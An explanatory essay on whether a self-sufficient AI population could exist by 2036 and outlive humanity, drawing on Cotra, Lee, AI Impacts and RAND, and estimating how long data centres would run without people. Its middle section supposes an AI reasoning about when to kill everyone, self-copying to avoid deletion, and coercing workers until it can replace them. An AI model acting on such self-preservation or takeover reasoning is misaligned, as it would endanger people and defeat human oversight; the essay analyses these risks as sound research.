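# Could AI outlive humans within ten years? How to judge the claim and the timelines behind it

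## What the claim means and how to state it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could outlive humanity means both that every human being might die and that AI systems would continue to exist afterwards, repairing themselves and multiplying. It is part of a wider debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, as did the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Amadori, Behrens et al., *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The statement gave no date and did not address what would happen to the AI systems. Anyone who adds "within ten years" has to specify what they expect to have happened by then.

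Today's leading AI systems are software. A company makes one by running a training process over enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks, which produces a very large file of numbers called the model. Running the model means loading that file onto specialised chips, which sit by the thousand in data centres, buildings that need a great deal of electricity and constant cooling. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running another copy costs more because it occupies chips. Making those chips takes a long chain of mines, refineries, machine makers and chip factories ("fabs"), with people working at every stage. A "population" of AI systems means the copies running at one time, and the hardware limits how large it can get.

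### Four events that people run together

Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Suppose that by 2031 banks, ministries and armies have handed most of their decisions to AI, and a parliament votes to switch the systems off. The order fails because the systems have copied themselves to places nobody can reach, and half the officials who should carry it out depend on them. People have permanently lost control, but they are all still alive, and they still run the power stations that the AI needs.

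Real cases may lack the clear dividing line in that story. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats human control as a matter of degree and adds that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. In one of its examples, AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court system, and judges lose control of the courts even though no AI has taken control.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, and it could happen without AI. A large enough asteroid could have killed everyone in 1950, before there was an AI industry.

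If the disaster were a virus next year instead of the asteroid, the buildings would survive, and chips in some data centres would keep working through their queues after the last person died. Batteries and generators would cover the first power cuts, but eventually a part such as a cooling pump would fail with nobody there to replace it. AI would literally have outlived humanity by however long the hardware ran unattended. This would make the loose claim true, though hardly anyone who worries about AI means it.

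A self-sufficient AI population could exist without people having been killed or having lost control. In 2035, for example, robots might mine the quartz, run the fabs and repair the power lines, while inspectors could halt any part of the work and people lived comfortably off the proceeds. The machines would be able to carry on without people, even if they never had to.

Published writing on AI risk often puts several of these outcomes under one heading. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for a family of predictions, which they say includes futures where civilization collapses but people survive, or where people live on in permanent subjection. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses "existential risk" for lasting disempowerment, collapse without recovery and threats to humanity's existence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025)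 distinguishes a "bounded" loss of control from a "strict" one, whose harm nobody could ever contain or reverse, with extinction as the chief example. It also quotes a common definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and notes that, read literally, this would cover a world where nobody is left to regain it.

A probability of "existential catastrophe" in this broad sense is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction, because it also counts outcomes with survivors. It doesn't measure the probability of self-sufficient AI, which could come about without a catastrophe.

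People can confuse the dates for loss of control and extinction in the same way. In a post on X that Amadori and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. He expected the loss of control to come through economic competition or what he called "psychological parasitism". Amadori and colleagues do not date the post, but it can be no later than their 2025 paper. Counting from 2025, his window for loss of control runs from 2026 to 2030 and his window for extinction from 2035 to 2045, so only the start of the extinction window falls before the end of 2036. These are one man's estimates, and the quoted sentence doesn't explain how he reached them. They do show how a person can sincerely call the danger close and extinction distant, so a reader who takes "1 to 5 years" as the time until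 extinction has misread him.

### Cotra's definition

The most careful account of self-sufficiency is *Self-sufficient AI*, a post Ajeya Cotra published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 5 January 2026. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population includes both the AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them: their chips, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

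To outlive humans, AI systems running on hardware like today's would first need many robots to maintain their power lines, cooling systems and buildings, all of which decay. Repairs only delay a machine's failure, so the AI systems would also need to be able to make replacements for whatever wears out.

Then they have to grow. For a while they could do this through software alone, by making themselves smaller and more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, growth requires mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and building new data centres and power stations to run the chips.

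"Indefinitely" makes the requirement much harder. Cotra asks for growth over orders of magnitude until the systems reach physical limits. They would have to find new energy sources and raw materials as the old ones ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. This would take science well beyond what people know now. Cotra expects that such a population would quickly train far more capable successors, but she does not require it, because she wants the threshold to be minimal.

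A threshold that requires so much new science may not be minimal. A machine economy that sustained itself for five hundred years and then ran out of some mineral would not meet the "indefinitely" condition, though it would have outlived us by any ordinary standard. Cotra is looser in her forecast, where she describes AIs that could probably go on living, growing and evolving "for centuries". The definition is best read this way, as steady upkeep and growth with no foreseeable point at which the lack of people would stop them.

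The word "suddenly" also matters because it means everyone dies at once, with no handover and nobody left to train the robots. But the factories, stockpiles and power stations remain intact, whereas a nuclear war would damage them.

The test depends on what has been deployed as well as on what AI can do. Cotra imagines an AI system that could run the whole chain if its owners let it, in a world where people still build and maintain the power plants by hand. If everyone there died, the AI might not manage to build and send out robots before the grid failed, although she allows that it might find some clever way around this. That world would therefore probably not pass. Cotra calls her idea similar to a definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. As Coinlive reports it, he defines AGI as AI powerful enough to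 carry on civilization by itself if all humans vanished and somebody had loaded it into robot bodies. Buterin's definition assumes the robot bodies are supplied, whereas Cotra's test requires that enough robots already exist in the right places.

This target mixes a question about technology with one about business decisions. Some might object to that, but Cotra thinks it makes the target better. She expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can, at most a couple of years after AI becomes able to do it. She argues that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important, and that a forecasting target should bring out that disagreement.

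### Why not simply say "AGI"?

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but each of those words is open to dispute. When the writer Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the standard, Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. But she did not think the disagreement mattered much. She thinks the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down" and tries not to use it.

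The meaning of self-sufficiency is harder to weaken, because one can picture the scenario and ask what would fail first. The concept also bears on the fear that AI might kill everyone. Cotra argues that AI systems that wiped out humanity before they could support themselves would destroy themselves too. The next section examines whether that argument holds. Asking about self-sufficiency also makes disagreements easier to see. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast for self-sufficient AI "absolutely crazy".

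In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra observes that changing the exact definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect it within a few years. Two people who disagree over whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2040 may just have different events in mind.

### Weaker versions

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, as Cotra says, and much that matters could happen before it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, she proposed two ways to loosen the test. The first is to ask how many living people a given AI population still needs. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and track the number as it falls. The second is to ask how skilled those people must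 be. A fab might depend on specialists with decades of practice, or it might need only manual workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them.

Cotra asked Lee to consider a society of millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the jobs the robots couldn't. Lee didn't think a few thousand would be enough, because those jobs are spread all over the world. He estimated that a society relying on people working under AI direction would need tens of millions of them. But he agreed that such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra thinks these weaker milestones may matter more for policy than full independence from humans, because once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

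Another scale, from the later post in Planned Obsolescence, measures how much output an industry would lose if its people vanished. So far, every major sector would lose all of it, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything without people, "parity" for when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" for when output would rise without people. She applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, the chain of chips, fabs and power plants.

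Adequacy in AI production is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. Let *b* be the number of new working machines that each existing machine helps to make in a year with no people around, and *d* the share of machines that wear out in a year. Adequacy requires only that *b* be above zero, while a population that keeps growing needs *b* to stay above *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that every hundred robots build five more in a year while twenty break down. The stock would shrink by 15% a year and halve in a little over four years, so the machines would be dying out even though their factories ran without people.

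### The forecasts and the proposition

In her January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and that this was "more likely than not within ten". She made the ten-year date concrete by imagining a plague that kills everyone in the first quarter of 2036. In the debate, she stood by the ten-year forecast and added that it could very well happen sooner.

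Lee gave far lower odds in the same exchange. He put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, the earliest date that sounded plausible to him, compared with Cotra's more than 50% within ten. His median was fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra relies mainly on how fast AI is gaining ability and on hardware and software being automated side by side, while Lee relies mainly on how slowly things get built in the physical world.

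Neither figure is a probability that people will die, as Cotra's own estimates show. On 14 January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of that year and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She defined such a loss as AI systems under nobody's command that could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture them. Her estimates therefore imply at least a 2% chance that self-sufficient AI would exist without people having irrecoverably lost control.

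A claim fit for testing therefore leaves out whether anybody dies, and who is in charge. It also needs a fixed deadline. The end of 2036 falls nine to twelve months after Cotra's imagined plague, so it gives her forecast the better part of a year more than she asked for. An AI population that could not last without a few hundred human technicians would not count, nor would data centres that merely hum on until something breaks. Nobody can run the experiment, and Cotra expects an ambiguous stretch in which a few people still do odd jobs along the chain and it is unclear how far the machines could do without them. A judge in 2036 would have to work from what those people do and what would stop if they were gone. The proposition to test is this: *a self-sufficient AI population exists by the end of 2036.*

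## Would extinction caused by AI require AI that can run without people?

The proposition about 2036 could be true without anyone dying. It is relevant to human extinction only if Cotra is right that AI systems which wiped out humanity too early would destroy themselves. Then an AI with something to lose would wait until it could do without people, and the chance that such an AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 is at most the chance that a self-sufficient AI population exists by then. If she is wrong, AI could kill everyone in 2030 and stop working a few weeks later.

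### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, set out the reasoning in a blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The group was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second".

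AI Impacts grants that an AI might cause human extinction and asks what would happen to the AI afterwards. Suppose its goals stretch far into the future, such as running as many calculations as possible over the next thousand years. It would then have a reason to keep itself working, even if it placed no value on its own existence. For now, that depends on people, who run the power plants, replace broken parts, and make the chips. Chips last about five to seven years, and making them takes skills that engineers largely learn from one another on the job. If those people died, the power would fail, nobody would make new chips, and the calculations would stop, so the AI would fail to achieve its goal.

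An AI that reasoned this way might still kill everyone once it had the robots and skills to replace them, so the argument applies only while AI needs people.

### Could the AI get round the problem?

An AI could perhaps kill everyone first and learn the missing skills afterwards. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks an AI with long-term goals would be foolish to try, because its future would depend on abilities it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk to the AI but not remove it. Most people have the dexterity for any job in a chip factory but can't do those jobs without long training.

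Cotra's definition addresses part of this objection because it depends on what would happen if everyone died, regardless of what the AI has practised. An AI that would master the missing skills before its machines failed was therefore already self-sufficient when it acted. The possibility of learning afterwards is a reason to think that self-sufficiency could arrive sooner than a count of robots suggests, but it doesn't show that an AI could survive without being self-sufficient.

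The harder case is an AI that kills everyone without being sure it can survive alone, and then fails to. AI Impacts calls this risk unacceptable but doesn't consider what the AI would give up by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the AI could keep itself going after killing everyone, and *q* the chance that it would get to pursue its goals if it left people alone for now. An AI that cared only about those goals would do better to strike early whenever *p* is greater than *q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 90%, it waits. But if its developer plans to delete it next month and *q* has fallen to 2%, striking makes it five times as likely to get to pursue its goals. An AI could also strike too early by mistake, because it overrated its ability to run a chip factory. In either case, everyone could die without leaving a self-sufficient AI population behind. However, an AI able to kill eight billion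 people could probably avoid deletion by less drastic means, such as copying itself to computers elsewhere.

A more patient AI could practise every skill before it acted. AI Impacts replies that people would notice this much more easily than a hidden motive, since making semiconductors or running a power grid takes large buildings and a lot of equipment. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that a rogue AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to intervene. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also discusses the objection that an AI could not stay hidden long enough to mass-produce replacements for human industry. A commenter there answers that detection might not help if the AI spread faster than people could suppress it, but the commenter has in mind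 self-copying nanomachines, which nobody has built.

A simpler reason to doubt that practice would give the AI away is that companies are paying for it. If they automate as eagerly as Cotra expects, an AI that learned to run a chip factory would be doing what its owners had asked. Robots may spread in the same way. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, warned in September 2025 that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". AI Impacts itself worries that people might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating space probes. Visible preparations protect people only if someone sees them as dangerous and can stop them. But an AI that prepares successfully becomes self-sufficient before it kills anyone, so this objection is no reason to expect extinction earlier.

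The AI might instead keep the necessary people at work, by force or persuasion, until it could replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with a relevant skill, and those people live all over the world and may not share an ideology. That seems to overstate the difficulty. Technicians already maintain data centres for a salary, and most would probably carry on if they were still paid and didn't know who was ultimately paying them. Still, an AI that keeps tens of millions of workers alive hasn't caused human extinction. It may have ended human control, and it could kill its workers later, but if it did so before it could replace them, it would lose the people it needs to keep running.

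### An AI that does not mind ending

All of this assumes an AI that needs to survive. AI Impacts states this assumption and isn't sure that powerful AI would have long-term goals. If it had none, the need to survive would no longer deter it from killing everyone, but it would also have less reason to do so. The usual argument that AI would attack people relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. An AI whose only goal was to finish a task this afternoon would gain little from taking over the world.

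This reply works less well for an AI whose goals are long-term but don't require its presence. If an AI's only goal were that nobody ever pollute a river again, it would have nothing left to do once everyone was dead, and breaking down a month later wouldn't undermine that goal. AI Impacts accepts a similar possibility, that an AI might kill others and then itself, as some people do, but finds this less worrying than an AI that kills to gain power.

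One reader of the post made a more general complaint. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days and thought it an interesting question how many more. But the reader found the post little help in answering it, because it made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective" and so missed obvious ways to ease the difficulties. One such way would be for an AI to run on a tenth of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares. This would stretch a six-year supply to about sixty years if the spares didn't spoil in storage, though the AI would still need electricity and someone, or something, to swap the chips. Partial solutions like this reduce what an AI needs from people but don't show that it already needs nothing from them. Anyone judging the claim should ask about such solutions for each thing the AI needs.

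### The RAND study

AI Impacts asks whether an AI would have a motive to kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, leaves motive aside and examines whether AI would have the means. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, a team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by finding a way AI could kill every last person, and they didn't count the collapse of society as success.

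They looked at three threats. The hypothesis held up for nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The warheads couldn't contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Vermeer's team judged an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. He notes, however, that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers could not determine whether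 extinction by this route was likely and could not rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and Vermeer's team concluded that enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that AI's role in causing it is unclear. They also considered combined threats, which would be more dangerous because each would have to do less on its own.

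So the team did not confirm its hypothesis, though Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about. He says an AI would need four things: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing, and the ability to carry on without people to support it. The team thinks an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

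RAND gives a different reason why the AI would have to be able to run without people. Killing most of humanity would bring down the infrastructure that AI runs on while there were still survivors to find. Even an AI with no interest in its own future would face this problem, so RAND's argument partly closes the gap that AI Impacts left open.

Extinction caused by AI would only partly require AI that can run without people, because RAND's requirement is weaker than Cotra's. An AI trying to cause extinction has to last until the final survivors are dead, which might take a few years, while a self-sufficient AI population has to keep itself going indefinitely. A few power stations and a stock of robots that nobody could replace might be enough to kill everyone, even if they broke down afterwards. The requirement is even weaker if the AI uses warming gases. Vermeer says these would persist for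 hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep heating the planet long after the AI had stopped. The Sociable's summary of the minimum capabilities for that route includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction, but not survival without human maintainers.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that Vermeer's team had given no reason why a future AI would use only three methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than itself. Its main criticism was that RAND had asked how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, when those who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly one in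 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control by similar means, or by manipulating what people believe, could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, it argued.

A commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction, and asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The reply was that killing a population is easy once you rule it, as past genocides show, and that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to do it.

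The Observatory is right that AI could take control more easily than it could cause extinction. In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a separate danger and call for emergency plans devoted to it. Taking control would still not be easy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that this year's International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, although Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

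But the rebuttal does little to weaken the link between extinction and self-sufficiency. An AI that rules a living population still has people to repair its power lines, and the Observatory suggests it could simply hire them. To keep running after killing them, it would first have to replace them. Having billions of years to do so makes eventual extinction more likely, but it is very weak evidence about what will happen by 2036. A takeover could bring the date forward, because an AI in command could order people to build its robots faster than they would have chosen to.

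### Routes that need no self-sufficient AI

People could use AI to kill everyone. Axios divides experts' fears into losing control of AI and turning it into a weapon. In the second case, a person, group or government supplies the intent, and the AI doesn't need to keep working after the attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy, but insists that severe harm is not extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and distance would fail to save even a small group. Human attackers would have the same difficulty reaching scattered survivors as RAND's hypothetical AI, and very few people want everyone dead, including themselves. Extinction through misuse wouldn't require AI that can run without people, so if the risk is small, it must be for other reasons.

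The limit also doesn't apply to accidents. *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal Cambridge Prisms: Extinction, lists accidental disasters and unintended damage to the environment among the dangers of new technology. An AI that caused such a disaster would not have planned for its own survival, because it would not have planned to kill anyone. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is good evidence against an accidental version of those three threats but weaker evidence about anything else. The RAND report also describes a less direct danger. If a catastrophe left only a small population, a later natural disaster could kill the survivors, and the AI that caused the catastrophe might have stopped running decades before then. This whole sequence is very unlikely to be complete by 2036.

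The same is true of a gentle decline in population. Another reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that technology is already extinguishing humanity by making life so enjoyable that people stop having children. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction itself. The difference matters for a ten-year claim because, even if all births stopped tomorrow, most people now living would still be alive at the end of 2036.

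Finally, AI could remain after a disaster it didn't cause, such as an asteroid impact or a natural plague. The chance of self-sufficient AI limits how likely AI systems are to then outlive us in the full sense, but not how likely the disaster is.

For extinction caused by AI, the limit covers the deliberate killing of everyone by an AI that needs to survive and judges correctly what its survival requires. It doesn't cover misuse, accidents, an AI indifferent to its own end, or one that gambles or miscalculates. Write *X* for "AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036" and *S* for "a self-sufficient AI population exists by then". The most that follows is

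P(*X*) ≤ P(*S*) + P(*X* without *S*).

Someone who gives self-sufficient AI a 3% chance by 2036 therefore can't conclude from that alone that the risk of extinction from AI is below 3%. They also need to estimate the risk of extinction from AI that would stop running when we died out or soon after.

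## What people now do to keep AI running

For an AI population to be self-sufficient, machines would have to take over all the work people now do for AI, so the chance of this happening by the end of 2036 depends partly on how much work that is. To see what the work is, suppose everyone vanished this evening and left the machinery intact. Today's AI systems would keep running for a while with nobody tending them or their power supply, and the length of that period is their unattended running time. They would stop once they lacked any one of electricity, cooling, working servers or, after some years, new chips.

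### Electricity and cooling

Power grids store little of the electricity they carry, so power stations have to match demand from second to second. Control software and the governors on turbines make the small corrections. People plan which stations will run, route power around damaged lines, and restart stations that have shut down automatically to protect their equipment.

AI makes this balancing harder. According to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), a data centre's demand can rise or fall within seconds by as much as a factory or a town uses. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, says a gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as Boston, and half of that can disappear and return within seconds. Training a new model causes the worst swings because all the chips work in unison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024),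 Meta's account of building one family of models, reports swings of tens of megawatts.

404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes what happened when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid with 67 million customers in 13 American states. The power only flickered in homes from Washington DC to Chicago, so the automatic controls coped. On an abandoned grid, each such shock could knock out a line or a power station that nobody would restore, leaving the grid weaker for the next shock.

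How long the grid lasted would depend largely on its fuel. Gas-fired stations have the least fuel in reserve. They burn gas as it arrives by pipeline, so a failed compressor upstream could stop them within hours or days. Coal stations keep weeks of fuel on site, but people drive the bulldozers that push it onto the conveyors, and the bunkers that feed the boilers hold only about a day's worth. A nuclear reactor contains enough fuel for more than a year, but it shuts itself down if it loses its connection to the grid, and its operators have to restart it. Hydroelectric stations would probably last longest, since rivers refill the reservoirs and many stations already run with nobody on site. Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel either, though most of them synchronise with the grid and stop when it fails.

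A data centre in Norway, where nearly all electricity comes from water, might therefore have power for weeks or even months. In Poland, which still burns a lot of coal, or in Texas, where gas is the largest source, a few days seems more likely. France has plenty of nuclear fuel, but one large disturbance could shut down many reactors at once. These durations are engineering judgement, because no one has tested how long a national grid would run without people. The ranking of the fuels is therefore more reliable than the number of days.

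Some AI companies generate their own power. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Elon Musk's company xAI set up as many as 35 gas turbines to get its Colossus data centre running quickly. A site like that could keep running if the grid collapsed, but it would still need gas.

Data centres typically have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with enough fuel for one to three days. An AI trying to survive could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its servers. If it cut the site's power use by nine-tenths, two days of diesel might last somewhat less than twenty days, because generators are less efficient at low load.

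Cooling is nearly as urgent, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) gives the best operating conditions as 18 to 27°C and 40 to 60% humidity. If the pumps or fans stopped, the servers would shut down within minutes to prevent damage. Large sites have spare pumps and fans, so the cooling might run unattended for weeks or months if the power stayed on. This is a guess, because operators only know how cooling performs when technicians change the filters and treat the water.

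### Servers that fail

The data on servers are much better, because AI companies log every fault that stops a training run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's calculations. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them, or about 1.8 a day.

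Suppose, pessimistically, that every one of these destroyed a server for good. If the rate stayed constant, the share of servers still working after *t* days would be

e^(−0.0018*t*).

Half of them would be gone after about 385 days, and about 4% would be left after five years.

The real losses would probably be slower, because most interruptions don't destroy anything. Training ties thousands of chips together so closely that a fault in one can stop the whole job, but copies of a finished model can run separately, so a broken server takes down only the copies that depend on it. Many faults also clear when the machine restarts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers with 504 GPUs. Ten of those produced a GPU error code, and in all ten the standard remedy was to reset the chip, reboot the server or restart the program, any of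 which software can do without anyone touching the machine.

The same few machines also tend to fail repeatedly. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. If one hardware interruption in ten permanently disabled a server, interruptions alone would take ten and a half years to disable half of Meta's servers, but most of the chips would have worn out by then.

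Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers a day, nearly three times the rate in the worked example. If 78% of those failures destroyed a server, half the servers would be gone in less than five months. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If those percentages refer to servers and nobody repaired them, IBM would lose half its servers in 14 to 34 months.

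Meta's training runs have become more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that an earlier Meta run on 992 GPUs had to restart about every 14 hours, or roughly 14 times a day per 1,000 servers. The comparable rate for Llama 3 was just under four. But the paper also reports that Nvidia's H100 chip has memory errors about three times as often as the older A100. The network connecting the servers seems much less of a worry. At the Chinese company Alibaba, only 0.051% of the switches that link racks of servers had a critical error or crash in a month.

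Meta's engineers had to step in significantly only three times in 54 days of training Llama 3, although the run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Automation can keep a training job running by replacing a faulty server with a spare, but people still have to repair the faulty one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data from an American supercomputer to estimate that large systems would need 5 to 20% more capacity to cover failures. At the pessimistic failure rate in the worked example, a 5% reserve would last four weeks without repairs, and a 20% reserve would last less than four months.

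All these failure rates come from buildings with maintenance staff. Cooling problems caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, but they would cause many more if nobody maintained the pumps. Even the most pessimistic calculation may therefore underestimate failures among servers left alone for years.

| What has to keep working | Likely time without people | Basis for the estimate |
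|---|---|---|
| Grid that relies on gas or coal | Hours to a few days | Engineering judgement |
| Grid that relies on hydroelectricity | Weeks, perhaps months | Engineering judgement |
| Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes, then one to three days | Common practice, but sites differ |
| Cooling, if power continues | Weeks to months | Guess |
| Half the servers, if power and cooling continue | Five months to several years | Measured failure rates, with an unknown share fatal |
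| The chips themselves | Several years | Rough estimate |

The times in the table can't be added together, because a server that could last three years is useless without power. Most AI hardware would probably stop within days, though some at well-placed sites might run for weeks or months. The failure rates per server are the most solid figures here, but servers would rarely be the first part of the system to fail.

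### The people who make the replacements

To get beyond those limits, an AI population would have to repair its power supply and eventually replace everything in the data centre. Planned Obsolescence describes the supply chain for new chips, which runs from quartz mines through wafers and lithography machines and depends at several points on very few places.

TSMC, whose leading factories are in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including ones designed by Nvidia and Google. In a modern chip factory, wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes on overhead rails, and computers route each box. People rarely touch the wafers, but they replace worn parts, adjust the machines, and work out why a batch has gone wrong.

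There is no agreed measure of how much of the work people still do. Cotra and Lee debated how automated fabs are without giving a figure, and Cotra suggested that someone research how much of TSMC's physical work is automated. Lee expected that machines already did most of the routine tasks and that people fixed the machines, including on night shifts. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate for Asterisk, pointed out that American attempts to bring chipmaking home have repeatedly faced a shortage of trained workers.

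Lee also imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained. He thought it quite possible that restarting the fabs would take decades, though he admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. His reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts likewise notes that other organisations have struggled to copy such local expertise.

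Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, and skilled workers assemble and test it. ASML's engineers then help keep it running at the customer's fab. Automating TSMC alone would therefore not replace the people who build its most important tools or the people who supply ASML.

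Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, produce around half of the silicon wafers used to make chips. The very pure quartz that the industry needs comes mostly from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Wafer makers melt their silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, because a less pure crucible would contaminate it. The crucibles wear out and have to be replaced. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in 2024, mining stopped, and the industry kept going by using stocks held elsewhere. An AI population could also use stocks for a while, but it would eventually need the mines again.

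Chips and power equipment also need copper, tungsten, gallium and many other metals, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. At some highly automated mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks haul iron ore while people supervise from far away, but mechanics still have to go to the trucks that break down. Cranes at a few ports also work without drivers, but a large cargo ship typically carries about twenty people, who spend much of the voyage on maintenance.

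Power stations need few people for what they produce. A large gas-fired station may employ a few dozen and a nuclear station several hundred, with hundreds of extra contractors during refuelling. Some hydroelectric stations have no permanent staff. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and they exclude the crews who repair power lines and the workers who make turbines and transformers. Replacing a power station takes far more people than running one, and it is slow. 404 Media reports that a data centre can be ready within a year, while new energy infrastructure for it could take a decade.

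### A list of 21 hurdles

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, has tried to list the abilities AI would need to replace all these people. His first list, from 2023, had 21 technical hurdles in six domains. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) rearranges them into five groups: maintaining and copying hardware, managing resources, sensing, learning, and communication. The hardware group includes diagnosing faults, supplying spare parts, running semiconductor factories, and self-replicating.

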